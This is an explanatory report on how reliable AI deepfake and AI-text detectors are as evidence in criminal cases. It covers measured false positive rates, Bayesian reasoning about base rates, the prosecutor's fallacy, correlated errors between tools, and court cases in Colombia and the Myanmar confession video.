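| Hive, images | Deshmukh and colleagues | 0 of 21 | 69.6% |
| TruthScan, images | Deshmukh and colleagues | 0 of 21 | 64.6% |
| Sightengine, images | Deshmukh and colleagues | 0 of 21 | 74.7% |
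| Reality Defender, images | Deshmukh and colleagues | 2 of 21 | 16.5% |
| Neural Defend, images | Deshmukh and colleagues | 3 of 21 | 1.3% |
| Hive, video | Lin and colleagues | 3 of 32 | 66.0% |
| AI or Not, video | Lin and colleagues | 19 of 32 | 17.0% |

Neural Defend and Reality Defender caught the most fakes in the harder test but also flagged the most real photos as fake. Hive, TruthScan and Sightengine flagged no real photos but missed about two thirds or more of the fakes. Neural Defend had the highest accuracy, but a prosecutor who wants to avoid charging an innocent person has more reason to choose Hive, TruthScan or Sightengine.

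The samples are too small to estimate false positive rates precisely. A tool that flags none of 21 real photos could still have a true false positive rate as high as about 13 percent. Reality Defender's 4 out of 32 is consistent with a true rate of about 5 to 28 percent. Both tests used either the tool's own verdict or a threshold of 0.5, so an officer who used Hive's recommended threshold of 0.9 should get fewer false positives but miss even more fakes.

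AI or Not flagged 19 of the real videos (59 percent) as fake, but only 3 percent of the real images. A user could not have judged its video tool by its record on images. A few of the 19 flags may have been fair, since a genuine news report that shows a deepfake could count as real in this test. That is unlikely to explain all of them, because Hive flagged only 3 of the same clips.

In this study, "FAR" means false acceptance rate, the share of fakes that a tool accepted as real. Lin and colleagues misread Hive's video figure of 65.96 percent as a sign that it tends to label real videos fake, when it means that Hive missed about two thirds of the fakes. A defence lawyer who repeated their claim in court would wrongly accuse Hive of that tendency.

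### Research detectors and newer fakes

An underfunded police laboratory is likely to try free software first. Lin and colleagues ran twelve academic detectors on the images and videos in which face-finding software had found a face. By the same arithmetic, these included 15 real images and 28 real videos. The detectors labelled between 6 and all 15 of the real images as fake, and between 21 and all 28 of the real videos, depending on the detector.

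F3Net, a frequency-based detector, had the highest image accuracy of the twelve detectors, at 89.4 percent, but it flagged all 15 real photographs as fake. Its accuracy could still be that high because 92 percent of the images were fake. Three of the detectors were designed to treat faces from different groups more evenly, and they flagged 6, 13 and 15 of the real photographs.

The video results also depend on how the researchers combined frame scores. They took ten frames from each clip, and if any scored above 0.5, they averaged only those frames. One high-scoring frame was therefore enough for a real clip to be labelled fake, as with Hive's rule for single frames. The researchers chose this rule to avoid missing clips with only one altered frame.

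A detector from the company Kitware, which came from a US government research programme, flagged none of the 15 real images but caught only one of 173 fakes.

The free detectors in VendorBench-100 were just as uneven. Six of the 24 flagged more than half of the 21 real photos as fake. One of those six, a classifier that anyone can download, flagged 19 real photos but still had the highest accuracy of any free detector in the test. Its accuracy was 81 percent, compared with 79 percent for labelling every image fake.

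Newer AI video has made the problem harder. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine research detectors on 271 real clips of one person speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer, and on 2,420 fakes of similar scenes made with seven recent generators. The detectors' equal error rates, measured at the threshold where a detector wrongly flags real clips at the same rate as it misses fakes, ranged from 35.9 to 55.7 percent. At that threshold, even the best detector would flag more than a third of the real clips, and the worst would flag more than half, which is worse than chance.

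The real clips in DF26 were also easier than most police exhibits. The researchers kept only clips of at least 720p with one visible face and no text on the screen. However, all nine detectors had been trained on an older collection of face swaps, and none was a commercial tool. Newer training data did not always help. Retraining the best detector on clips from one new generator raised its average AUC on the other two kinds of scene from 0.76 to 0.82, but retraining it on clips from a different generator lowered the average to 0.72.

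Vendors could fix the false positive rate in advance and report how many fakes their tool still catches. Miyachi and Uys did this for BitMind's detector, in a version from April 2026. Its AUC on the videos in Deepfake-Eval-2024 was 0.822, slightly above the best commercial result they cite. But BitMind also published that the detector caught only 24 percent of the fakes when the threshold was set to flag 1 percent of real videos. An AUC is therefore of little use to a court that cares mostly about false accusations.

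None of these tests gives a separate false positive rate for genuine files that went through a messaging app, a screen recorder or a phone's night mode. They don't break the rate down by phone model, skin colour or country either. Lin and colleagues come closest, because their real items had circulated on social media, but their sample is too small to divide further.

### Photographs that litigants submit

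In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) studied the kinds of pictures that people submit in disputes over purchases, insurance and damage. They gathered 200 real photos, 20 in each of ten categories. An AI model described each photo, and six image generators used the descriptions to make 1,200 fakes. The 136 participants, who had no forensic training, each saw ten real and ten fake images. They knew that some were AI-made and labelled each one "real", "synthetic" or "unsure".

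Leaving out the "unsure" answers, participants called 35.8 percent of the real photos synthetic and missed 34.6 percent of the fakes. The errors varied by category:

| Category | Judgements on real photos | Real photos called synthetic | Fakes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipts and lists | 119 | 51.3% | 29.1% |
| Environmental damage | 197 | 38.6% | 27.6% |
| Car damage | 142 | 38.0% | 27.8% |
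| Food spoilage | 135 | 37.0% | 39.0% |
| Plant damage | 143 | 35.7% | 37.4% |
| Clothing defects | 160 | 32.5% | 38.3% |
| Electronics damage | 128 | 31.2% | 43.1% |
| Delivery scenes | 123 | 29.3% | 36.9% |
| Household damage | 28 | 28.6% | 37.2% |
| Product defects | 91 | 27.5% | 35.1% |

The receipts matter most for criminal cases, because a receipt can support an alibi. People who rejected real ones pointed to creases, blur and uneven printing, for example "the receipt is warped, not a clean rectangle". Thermal paper creases and warps, so they were treating signs of a real object as signs of forgery. Tan and colleagues conclude that telling people to watch for odd text won't help, because people already do, and suggest training them to recognise ordinary flaws in photographs.

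Participants were right 82 percent of the time when they were completely certain and far less often when they were unsure. The slowest fifth of answers were right 60.6 percent of the time, against 72 percent for the fastest fifth, probably because hard images took longer.

These results don't necessarily apply to police officers. Half of the images were fake, which may have made participants more suspicious than usual. However, an officer whose complainant insists that a photo is fake may be similarly suspicious. Participants in the DF26 study, mostly students at technical universities, watched silent five-second clips and called 24 percent of the real ones fake. They recognized only 25.2 percent of the fakes from one generator, LTX 2.3 working from a real first frame, so their judgments barely distinguished those fakes from real clips.

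In the study of legal evidence, general-purpose AI models made the opposite error of accepting fakes as real. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL each judged all 200 real photos and called none of them synthetic. But GPT-5.1 caught only 32 percent of the fakes, and Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the four, caught 58 percent. The four models caught an average of 5.9 percent of the fakes from Google's strongest image generator. They were still highly confident in their answers, and GPT-5.1 was right less often at its highest confidence level than at a middling one.

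Tan and colleagues think the models need unusually strong evidence before they call an image synthetic, possibly because of how developers trained them. The real photos came from public datasets and web searches, so some may have been in the models' training data, which would make the models more likely to accept them as real. With 200 photos, each model's actual false positive rate could be as high as 1.5 percent.

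An officer can't assume that every chatbot will be equally cautious. In VendorBench-100, Claude Opus 4.8 and Llama 4 Maverick flagged none of the 21 real images as fake, while GLM-5.2 flagged all of them. In the political deepfake test, GPT-5 flagged 2 of 32 real videos and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 10 (derived counts). Vendors have since replaced several of these models, and a new version may not have the old one's error rate.

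Tan and colleagues also tried three free detectors built for AI images. Each flagged at most 2.5 percent of the real photos, but they caught only 0, 1.2 and 9.2 percent of the fakes. They posed little risk to innocent people mainly because they flagged so few images of any kind. The study tested no commercial detectors and included no injury photos, crime scenes or surveillance footage.

### Voices

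The audio study that tested the most languages, *When Spoof Detectors Travel* (Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues, 2026), measured only missed fakes, because its collection contains no real speech. The researchers produced 2,732 hours of synthetic speech in 66 languages with 24 open speech synthesisers and ran 11 public detectors on it. They set each detector's threshold at the equal error rate on older benchmarks, then counted how much of the synthetic speech it rejected.

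Detection rates varied widely by language. The detector Nes2Net flagged 99.8 percent of the synthetic Chechen but only 0.01 percent of the synthetic Catalan. Another detector, AASIST3, flagged 99.85 percent of the Danish fakes but only 0.24 percent of the Welsh ones, although the same synthesiser had made both.

A detector that catches nearly all synthetic Chechen may recognise synthesis very well, or it may flag almost any Chechen speech because the language is unfamiliar. Without testing it on real Chechen recordings, we can't tell which. The difference could decide the case of a Chechen speaker whose genuine phone call is in evidence.

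A detector can do well on a collection of fakes simply by flagging a large share of all recordings, and AASIST3's results show why this is a serious possibility. It had the best average across the 66 languages, catching about 90 percent of the fakes. But its equal error rate on the benchmarks used to set the threshold was about 41 percent, so at that setting it also flagged about 41 percent of the real speech in those benchmarks.

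Borodin and colleagues deliberately left out real speech, and they acknowledge that their results don't measure errors on it. Recordings from existing collections would differ from the synthetic speech in microphone, speaker and room, and a detector could tell the two apart by those differences alone. A fair test would need real recordings in each language, made under matching conditions.

Phukan and colleagues did include real speech, in Tamil, Hindi, Thai, Indonesian, Malay and Vietnamese. They tested a detector trained on English and Chinese, and its equal error rate was 6.76 percent on those two languages and 28.13 percent on the other six. At the equal-error threshold, the detector would wrongly flag more than a quarter of the real speech in those six languages. Phukan and colleagues attribute the decline to differences between the languages, though the recordings also came from different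 sources.

An officer would normally use the software's default threshold, so the 28.13 percent is not the false positive rate they would see. The study gives no separate rate for each language, so a court in Hanoi can't look up the figure for Vietnamese. Training on the six languages greatly reduced errors. The team's own detector, trained on all eight languages, reached an equal error rate of 2.78 percent on the South-East Asian benchmark.

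The fakes in this benchmark are also unusual because they are real recordings that the researchers compressed with neural codecs and rebuilt, with the same words and voice as the original. This imitates one step in how new voice generators work, but a detector trained on the benchmark also learns to flag genuine speech that has passed through a neural codec. If a calling app used such a codec to save bandwidth, the detector could flag every real call made on it. Neither of the two audio tests gives a false positive rate for real speech over a telephone line or a calling app.

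## What does a positive result prove?

A positive result makes it more likely that an item is AI-made, but how likely depends on the odds before anyone ran the tool. Take an invented detector that flags 90 percent of fake clips and 5 percent of genuine ones, which would make it better than the video tools in the previous section. Its likelihood ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18, because a flag is 18 times more probable when the clip is fake. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, then takes a simple form:

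odds after the flag = likelihood ratio × odds before the flag

Suppose police run the detector on 10,000 clips, of which 100 are fake. The odds that any one clip is fake start at 100 to 9,900, or 1 to 99. A flag raises them to 18 to 99, which is a probability of 18/117, or about 15 percent. Counting gives the same answer. The detector flags 90 of the 100 fakes and 495 of the 9,900 genuine clips, so only 90 of its 585 flags are right. If half the clips are fake, the same detector is right about 95 percent of the time when it flags one:

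| Share of the 10,000 clips that are fake | Fakes flagged | Genuine clips flagged | Chance that a flagged clip is fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | about 500 | 2% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 25% | 2,250 | 375 | 86% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |

For web text, there is now a decent estimate of the base rate, the share of items that are AI-made. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24 percent of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, ranging from 11.6 percent on the most heavily linked sites to 27.5 percent on the least linked. The share was near zero before 2022, so if a defendant can show that a letter dates from 2019, a flag on it is almost certainly false, whatever the detector's score. No comparable figure seems to exist for the clips and messages that people bring to police stations.

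### Screening thousands of clips, or judging one

*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) explains why a match can be strong evidence in a DNA case and weak evidence in mass surveillance. Multiplying the number of innocent items by the false positive rate gives the expected number of false matches. With a full DNA profile, this is far below 1 even among a million people, so a chance match is very unlikely. With the invented detector, it is 9,900 × 0.05 = 495, so a police unit that screens protest videos this way will flag hundreds of genuine ones.

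If 1 percent of clips are fake, a flag is right 95 percent of the time only when the likelihood ratio is about 1,900. A detector that catches 90 percent of fakes would then need a false positive rate below 0.05 percent. The tests of commercial image tools in the previous section used 21 and 32 real photographs, far too few to show a rate that low.

A flag from the best text detectors may already be strong evidence, even where AI text is rare, provided the exhibit resembles an ordinary web page. By Visokay and colleagues' figures, Pangram 4 catches roughly 87 percent of the AI texts in one standard benchmark, and it flagged 2 of 20,100 older web pages. That implies a likelihood ratio in the thousands, even allowing for the uncertainty in a count of two.

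But the likelihood ratio can be much lower for other kinds of text. Pangram's open model caught 72 percent of the AI texts in the same benchmark, at a threshold meant to flag 1 percent of human texts, so its ratio should be 72. The false positive rates already reported for real web pages are higher, at 4.5 percent in English and 28.5 percent in mixed languages. If the model catches AI text equally well there, the ratio falls to 16 and about 2.5. An expert who quotes 72 for a statement in two languages could overstate the evidence almost thirtyfold.

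Before any test, a single disputed clip is usually more likely to be fake than a clip in a screening programme, because somebody had a reason to pick it out. How much more likely depends on the reason. A woman who says she was never in the room shown in a video gives police real grounds to suspect that it is fake. An officer shown beating a protester has a motive to call the video fake whether or not it is, so that complaint should barely change the odds.

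A clip that police found by screening keeps its low starting odds even if it is the only exhibit in court. *In Defence of Subjectivity* (Bozza, Taroni and Aitken, 2026) uses DNA to show how the starting odds depend on the way police found the suspect. If police stop a man without an alibi 500 metres from a burglary, a judge might reasonably start with a 1 in 100 chance that the DNA is his. If police found him through a national database search and nothing else links him to the city, the starting probability is far lower. A court should therefore ask how a flagged video came to police attention and how many other files police ran through the tool.

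### Who sets the starting odds?

Cuellar (2025), in *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony*, describes the usual division of labour, in which the expert supplies the likelihood ratio and the judge or jury supplies the starting odds and combines the two. Bozza and colleagues defend a strict version of this because only the court sees the whole case. An expert who testifies that a clip is "probably fake" has chosen some starting odds and begun to decide the case. A detector's percentage has the same problem, because the vendor probably assumed a mix of real and fake files without any particular court in mind.

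The expert also has to justify the ratio. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic Science Activities* (2026), guidance for England and Wales, says that an expert should give a precise number only with enough good and relevant data. With limited data, the expert should give only an order of magnitude, such as between ten and one hundred times more probable. An expert who relies on experience alone should give no number and say that other experts may disagree. A laboratory's ratio of 18 for clean studio portraits would hardly qualify as a precise figure for a forwarded phone clip.

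Judges may object that nobody has statistics from which to choose starting odds, a difficulty Anne Ruth Mackor raised in a study of Dutch criminal cases. In reply, Bozza and colleagues suggest that a judge compare the suspicion with drawing a red ball from an urn. A judge who thinks a clip has a 10 percent chance of being fake should find that as likely as drawing red from an urn with 10 red balls and 90 white ones. The number is subjective, but the parties can challenge it once the judge has stated it.

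Their other answer is to try a range of starting odds and see whether the conclusion changes. Strong DNA evidence can lead to the same conclusion whether the odds start at 1 to 2, 1 to 1,000 or 1 to 1,000,000. With the invented detector, one flag gives probabilities of 90 percent, 1.8 percent and 0.002 percent from those three starting points. The judge's starting assumption would therefore settle the question, and the detector would contribute little.

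Lawyers still disagree about how far courts should use likelihood ratios and Bayes' rule. In *Algorithms on Trial*, Sallavaci describes critics of DNA software who say that likelihood ratios take over the jury's job and conflict with the presumption of innocence. She thinks they misunderstand both the expert's role and the presumption. In *What Goes Around Comes Around*, Spaić (2026) rejects Mackor's idea that judges could model whole cases with Bayes' rule, but treats its use for single items of forensic evidence as well established. A detector's result is a single item, so courts can apply the rule to it without taking a side in the dispute over whole cases.

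A magistrate with four minutes for a bail hearing is unlikely to do this arithmetic. The minimum useful step is probably to ask how likely the clip would seem to be fake without the tool's result.

### The prosecutor's fallacy

Skipping that question leads to a well-known error. In the trial behind the U.S. Supreme Court's *McDaniel v. Brown* (2010), a DNA expert testified that 1 person in 3,000,000 would share the rapist's profile, which matched the defendant, Troy Brown. The prosecutor told the jurors that they could be "99.999967 percent sure", presenting the chance that a random innocent person would match as the chance that Brown was innocent. At a rate of 1 in 3,000,000, nearly 90 people in the United States would have matched in 1994. The Supreme Court accepted that equating the two chances was an error but still considered the DNA match powerful evidence. The UNC School of Government's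 *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium* records a ruling in another case that a trial court erred by admitting DNA testimony of this kind.

Applied to a detector, the fallacy is to argue that because the tool wrongly flags only 5 percent of genuine clips, a flagged clip has a 95 percent chance of being fake. If the starting odds that the clip is fake are 1 to 99, the correct figure is 15 percent. Cuellar restates the fallacy as the assumption that the starting odds are even. People find it convincing because with even odds the correct figure is 94.7 percent, so anyone who assumes that a clip is equally likely to be fake or genuine will not notice the mistake.

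A murder case that Cuellar describes, with details changed, shows how misleading a high likelihood ratio can be. The victim's jacket was missing the pull tab from one zip, and a year later police found a matching tab in the defendant's backyard. The jacket's seller had ordered 5,000,000 such zips for that state in a single year. With a guess at the number of other zips around, the likelihood ratio was 101, but the odds that the tab came from the victim's jacket were only about 1 in 5,000,000.

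*McDaniel v. Brown* also shows why a false positive rate has to come from the right comparison group. Two of Brown's brothers lived in the same trailer park, and a later report put the chance that at least one of them would also match the DNA at 1 in 132, so the general population was the wrong comparison. Similarly, a false positive rate measured on pristine files is the wrong one for a disputed video that may be a genuine clip compressed by a messaging app.

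Defence lawyers can make the opposite mistake and dismiss a flag as worthless. A flag that raises the probability of AI generation from 1 percent to 15 percent is still evidence, and it may well justify asking for the original file. The Forensic Science Regulator wants experts to warn courts that findings can support one proposition over another without making it the more likely of the two. A printout from a detection website needs the same warning.

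### What the prosecution still has to prove

Even certainty that a clip is AI-made would not convict anybody. In a typical deepfake prosecution, the state has to prove that:

1. AI made or altered the item.
2. The accused made or shared it.
3. The accused knew that it was fake.
4. The law forbids what the accused did.

A detector's result bears only on whether AI made or altered the item. *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 1B (2026)*, a paper by a vendor's researchers on a commercial image detector, warns that a score cannot establish authorship, intent, liability or provenance. Some offences, however, don't require proof of knowledge.

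The Forensic Science Regulator's guidance also distinguishes where a trace came from, what somebody did, and whether that was a crime, and it leaves criminal liability to the court. Proof that the accused shared a clip has to come from account records, a seized phone or a witness. Proof of knowledge might come from messages in which the accused discusses making the clip.

Doubts about each point also add up. Suppose a court is 95 percent sure that a clip is fake. If it is fake, the court is 90 percent sure that the accused posted it, and if the accused did post it, 80 percent sure that they knew it was fake. The chance that all three are true is about 68 percent, although none looks especially weak.

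A detector's flag can even count in favour of someone who only forwarded a clip. If police needed software to discover that the clip was fake, an ordinary viewer may well have believed it. In one experiment described in the previous section, viewers recognised only about a quarter of one generator's fakes.

A flag proves even less when the flagged item is the accused's own alibi video. At most, it shows that the video is poor evidence of where the accused was. It doesn't place the accused at the crime scene or show who altered the file, which a cousin may have sharpened with an app before sending it on.

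### When three tools agree

Investigators who distrust one detector will try another. If two tools each have a likelihood ratio of 18 and make their mistakes independently, two flags have a combined likelihood ratio of 18 × 18 = 324. With prior odds of 1 to 99, one flag gives a probability of 15 percent, two give about 77 percent, and a third independent flag would raise it to 98 percent. If all the tools are the same software under different names, the probability stays at 15 percent however many of them agree.

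Most pairs of tools probably fall somewhere in between. The second flag multiplies the odds by:

(share of the fakes flagged by the first tool that the second also flags) ÷ (share of the genuine clips flagged by the first tool that the second also flags)

Tools trained on the same public collection of images are likely to repeat each other's mistakes. If the second tool repeats 30 percent of the first tool's false positives and catches 90 percent of the fakes the first tool caught, a second flag triples the odds that an image is fake. That raises the probability from about 15 percent to about 35 percent.

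Sally Clark, an English solicitor whose two infant sons had died suddenly, was convicted after the court heard a calculation that treated the deaths as independent. As Cuellar recounts, the paediatrician Roy Meadow squared the chance of one cot death, 1 in 8,500, to get 1 in 73 million for two, although brothers share genes and a home. Presenting a 5 percent error rate as 0.25 percent because two detector websites agreed would repeat that mistake.

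Some pairs of tools do err independently. Visokay and colleagues tested Pangram's open model, a trained classifier, and Binoculars, which measures predictability, on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022. Both tools flagged 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. Flags from two tools this different are therefore much stronger evidence of AI writing than a flag from one.

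Pangram 4 missed 36 percent of the AI texts that the same company's open model had missed, but only 4 percent of those the open model had caught. Visokay and colleagues left Pangram 4 out of their estimate because including it would "count the same evidence twice". This overlap matters most to someone trying to prove that a text is human, because the second "human" result adds less evidence than it seems to.

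Asking several chatbots is no safer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models (2025)* reports that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on one set of tests and 60 percent on another. These rates were at least about double what chance would produce, and the errors of more accurate models overlapped more. The tests did not involve spotting deepfakes, but they suggest that agreement between chatbots is weaker evidence than it looks. *Phantom Evidence (2026)*, a paper on AI and false findings in science, says more generally that correlated positives are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that this number levels off as more positives are added.

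Results from tools that did not flag the clip are also evidence. A pass from the invented detector divides the odds that the clip is fake by 9.5, since the detector passes 95 percent of genuine clips and 10 percent of fakes. If three independent tools with these error rates produce one flag and two passes, the combined result divides the odds by about five. A police report that mentions only the flag therefore presents results that favor the accused as evidence against them.

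### A proposal to require agreement

In July 2026 Ali, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute in London, argued in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* that forensic examiners should look for the explanation that best fits several signals. Ali proposed requiring at least two signals to agree before an examiner treats an image as AI-made, and mentioned Scots law, which doesn't let a single witness prove a crucial fact in a criminal case. However, the signals in the study are detectors and a watermark check, whereas a criminal lawyer would normally take independent evidence to mean something like a phone, an account record or a person who saw the event.

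Ali ran three free detectors on 2,000 images that people had posted on X as the work of OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 model, and on 2,000 real photographs from Flickr. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the results:

| Rule for calling an image AI-made | Real photos flagged | AI images caught | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a flagged image is AI-made, from odds of 1 to 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
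| At least one tool flags it | 20.7% | 95.7% | 4.6 | 4% |
| At least two tools flag it | 1.7% | 69.5% | 42 | 30% |
| All three tools flag it | 0% | 6.5% | at least 36 | at least 27% |

Requiring two flags cut the false positives by more than nine tenths but also lost about a quarter of the true positives. That helps anyone at risk of a false accusation. The top row also shows what happens when a complainant tries three websites and keeps the most incriminating result. Of the three detectors that caught most of the fakes, the best had a likelihood ratio of about 14 on its own, so agreement between two detectors roughly tripled the strength of the evidence. If the prior odds that a photo is fake are 1 to 99, though, a photo with two flags is still more likely to be real than fake. The zero in the bottom row can't establish certainty either, because it is compatible with a false positive rate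 of 0.18 percent.

The free tools also shared mistakes. They flagged 336, 110 and 1 of the real photographs. If their errors had been independent, about 19 photos would have received two or more flags, but 33 did. Ali measured the overlap between detectors only on AI images, so the study doesn't explain this. However, the two tools that made nearly all the errors both build on the same image model, SigLIP2, which an officer couldn't tell from their names.

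Requiring signals to agree also may not be better than using one good tool. Ali tested Hive's commercial detector on 400 of the images, and it flagged none of the 200 real ones and 84 percent of the others. A rule requiring any two of the five signals was more accurate overall, at 94.8 percent against Hive's 92 percent, but it flagged four real photos. On this small sample, an innocent person would have been safer with Hive alone. Ali acknowledges that a stricter threshold on a single tool also reduces false positives, and leaves that comparison to later work.

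The watermark check is probably the most independent signal in the study, because it doesn't rely on how the picture looks. SynthID, which Google DeepMind developed and OpenAI adopted, hides a pattern in an image when the generator makes it. OpenAI's checker found the pattern in 36 of the 200 AI images and none of the 200 real ones. The earliest marked image dated from 25 April 2026, almost a month before OpenAI announced the watermark. Because 82 percent of the AI images had no watermark, its absence means very little. The study didn't test whether OpenAI's tool also marks real photographs that someone has only asked it to retouch. If it does, finding a watermark may mean less than it seems.

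### When only a forwarded copy survives

Ali's rule works best when there are several kinds of evidence to compare, but in many police cases there is only a clip that has passed through a dozen phones. No one can examine the camera, and the metadata is gone. Every image Ali took from X had lost its record of origin because the site removes it on upload. Perhaps nobody knows whether a hidden watermark would have survived the forwarding. The only results left to compare come from detectors run on the same damaged file.

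Two detectors can make errors for the same reason, such as compression. Suppose that two tools from different companies each flag 5 percent of genuine original files, but that compression raises this to 20 percent. If the tools still catch 90 percent of fakes, each flag multiplies the odds that a compressed file is fake by 4.5, and two flags multiply them by about 20. If the odds were 1 to 99 before testing, two flags raise the probability that the file is fake to 17 percent, hardly more than a single flag would on an uncompressed file. A witness who used the published 5 percent rate for both tools would calculate 77 percent. These numbers are invented, but nobody knows the real error rates for forwarded phone clips. Ali's photographs can't provide them, because Flickr users uploaded those photographs between 2004 and early 2014.

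Missing metadata, or a missing record of origin, should not in itself count against the accused. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (Dashti, 2026) discusses this for the International Criminal Court, which often depends on videos from war zones. Messaging apps strip metadata and ordinary witnesses' phones often create no signed record of origin, so Dashti treats the absence of such a record as normally neutral. In Bayesian terms, its likelihood ratio is about 1, because forwarded genuine clips lack metadata roughly as often as forwarded fakes do. The absence is no longer neutral if the record should have existed and there are signs that somebody removed it.

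Evidence from outside the file is often available, and compression doesn't affect it. Dashti lists ways to check a video's place and time, including satellite images, weather data and witness testimony. If a second bystander filmed the same beating from across the street, that video is far better evidence about the first clip than another detector result. These checks also help the accused. If a court accepted only detector results, a defendant with a genuine clip would have no other way to defend it. Gazis and colleagues also treat detection as one part of an evidence package, along with a documented chain of custody and a record of every change to the file.

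This takes time and money, which the defence often lacks. Dashti would let a party trigger a closer examination by pointing to a concrete oddity in the item or its history, without proving that it is fake. The same would apply to prosecutors who call a defence video synthetic. A detector's flag could support such a request, but it would not settle whether the item is fake. Dashti also argues that a court should not reject a challenge as too vague when the other side controls the material needed to make it specific. That could matter a great deal to an accused person whose original video is on a phone the police have seized and never examined.

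## What has happened when police and courts relied on AI detection?

There seems to be no public case of a court convicting or jailing someone because an AI detector wrongly flagged genuine material. The clearest example of a criminal court relying on a detector is in Colombia, where judges tested a lawyer's brief and were probably right that it was AI-generated. Detectors played a smaller part, or none, in the other well-known cases.

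### Colombia's Supreme Court tests a brief

Amanda Duque Arbeláez rented an apartment in Cali and went to court to claim ownership of it through long occupation. She swore that she didn't know where to find the registered owner, although he was her landlord. In September 2024 a criminal court convicted her of procedural fraud, which means deceiving a court to obtain a ruling, and sentenced her to 72 months, to be served at home. A regional court upheld the conviction. Her lawyer then sought cassation, a final review limited to certain kinds of error in the lower court's judgment.

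On 11 February 2026 the Supreme Court's criminal chamber refused to hear the appeal. According to Corte Suprema de Justicia's *AP760-2026* (2026), the judges suspected that the lawyer hadn't written the brief, so they ran it through two commercial detectors. Winston AI reported 7 percent human content, and the judges concluded from this that AI had produced the text. Copyleaks counted 3,314 words and reported a 100 percent probability of AI generation.

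In footnotes, the judges credited Winston AI with 99.98 percent "precisión" and Copyleaks with 99 percent, citing no source for either figure. The word could mean accuracy or the share of flags that are correct, but neither would give the false positive rate on Spanish legal prose, which the lawyer would have needed to dispute the result. The judges also gave no version or threshold for either tool. They didn't apply Colombia's statutory tests for scientific evidence, possibly because a brief is argument and not evidence.

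The brief is better proof than the scores. Its opening reads like advice on how to write an appeal, with one passage on what "must be shown" about the lack of conclusive proof and another on respectfully asking for an acquittal. The lawyer had evidently pasted in somebody's instructions without following them. A chatbot is the likelier source, though a senior colleague's notes could look much the same, and the judges compared the passage to another person's recommendations.

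The appeal would almost certainly have failed even without the detectors. The lawyer alleged a direct violation of the law, a ground that requires the appellant to accept the facts as the lower court found them, but then disputed those facts. The lawyer also invoked the defence of acting in strict fulfilment of a legal duty but cited no finding that Duque had acted under such a duty, and argued that the courts had misapplied the fraud article without naming the provision they should have applied instead. The judges looked for a reason to overlook these defects but found none, and their formal conclusion doesn't mention AI.

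OlarteMoure's *IA-prepared cassation appeal dismissed by the Court* (2026), a law firm's note, likewise describes the detector results as reinforcing a finding that the brief did not meet the minimum requirements. The results could still have affected how sympathetically the judges read the rest, but nobody outside the chamber can check this. Duque could still request reconsideration of the order through a procedure called *insistencia*, but no later challenge seems to have become public.

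A lawyer then ran the order itself through a detector, which rated it 93 percent AI. That doesn't show that the detector was wrong, because court staff may have used AI for drafting, and the order quotes the suspect brief over about four of its twenty pages. Even a perfect detector would find AI text in the order unless the lawyer had removed those quotations first.

Another lawyer got a score of 95 percent for a filing from 2019. This is much better evidence of error, because lawyers had no chatbot that could draft a Spanish legal brief that year. If the lawyer reported the score accurately, it shows that a high score on a Colombian legal document can be false, but not how often this happens. If a detector wrongly flagged 5 percent of old filings, a critic who tried twenty would expect to find one, and people rarely publish the nineteen that passed.

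### What the same court did without a detector

Five weeks after the Duque order, the criminal chamber refused another badly argued appeal, from a man serving 192 months for sexually abusing his son. His lawyer had stated in the brief that AI helped write it. In Corte Suprema de Justicia's *AP1902-2026* (2026), the judges cited the Duque case as one in which technological checks had revealed AI use. They set aside the question of how reliable such checks are, but listed reasons for doubt. The tools may react to passages copied from earlier rulings, to particular words or even to very good drafting. The judges added in a footnote that these have long been features of their own profession's writing, especially in standardised decisions.

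The judges said lawyers must check what they file, whatever the detectors' faults. They could enforce that duty without knowing who or what wrote the brief. The brief didn't name the accused, the victim or any witness, and it alleged a "false judgment of certainty", an error that doesn't exist in Colombian cassation law. A human could have made both mistakes. In the order, the judges complained that lawyers have long recycled briefs from unrelated cases and pasted in pages of case law.

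In a much more serious case, the chamber had also identified AI text by reading it. Osbert Orozco Pérez was on trial in Cali for sexual offences against a child. In September 2025, before closing arguments, the defence found a draft judgment in the digital case file that convicted him, sentenced him to 18 years and had the judge's signature. The judge said a clerk had uploaded an unrevised draft by mistake, and refused to step aside.

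According to Corte Suprema de Justicia's *STP21973-2025* (2025), the first court's draft conviction contained a passage that thanked the user for sharing the victim's testimony, offered an analysis of its value for a conviction, and ended with an offer to help write the reasons for the judgment. The Supreme Court judges cited no detector, but inferred from the passage's language, structure and content that a generative AI tool had apparently written it. In December 2025 they moved the case to another judge because the first court had prepared a conviction before hearing the final arguments. For the AI use, they only urged that court to follow the judiciary's guidelines.

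The defence could show the leftover chatbot text to anyone, and the court that had drafted those lines could have offered another explanation. When the evidence is a detector's percentage, the other side has nothing comparable to answer. But leftover chatbot text is available as evidence only when somebody has been careless.

Courts can also check whether the rulings cited in a brief exist. Two days after the Duque order, the Supreme Court's civil chamber gave a lawyer three days to explain citations to rulings that it couldn't find (Corte Suprema de Justicia, *AC739-2026*, 2026). A lawyer can show that citations are real by producing the rulings but, without drafts or notes, would struggle to prove that a human wrote a flagged brief.

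### The Myanmar confession

The best-known suspected false positive on a video in a criminal matter comes from Myanmar, where the public, not the police, used the detector. In March 2021, weeks after the military coup, state television showed Phyo Min Thein, the detained former chief minister of Yangon, saying he had given cash and gold to Aung San Suu Kyi, the ousted leader. He sat in a bare room and seemed to be reading. His voice sounded wrong, and in the poor copy that first circulated, his lips didn't match his words. People shared screenshots from an online detector that drew a red box around his face and labelled the video a deepfake with more than 90 percent confidence.

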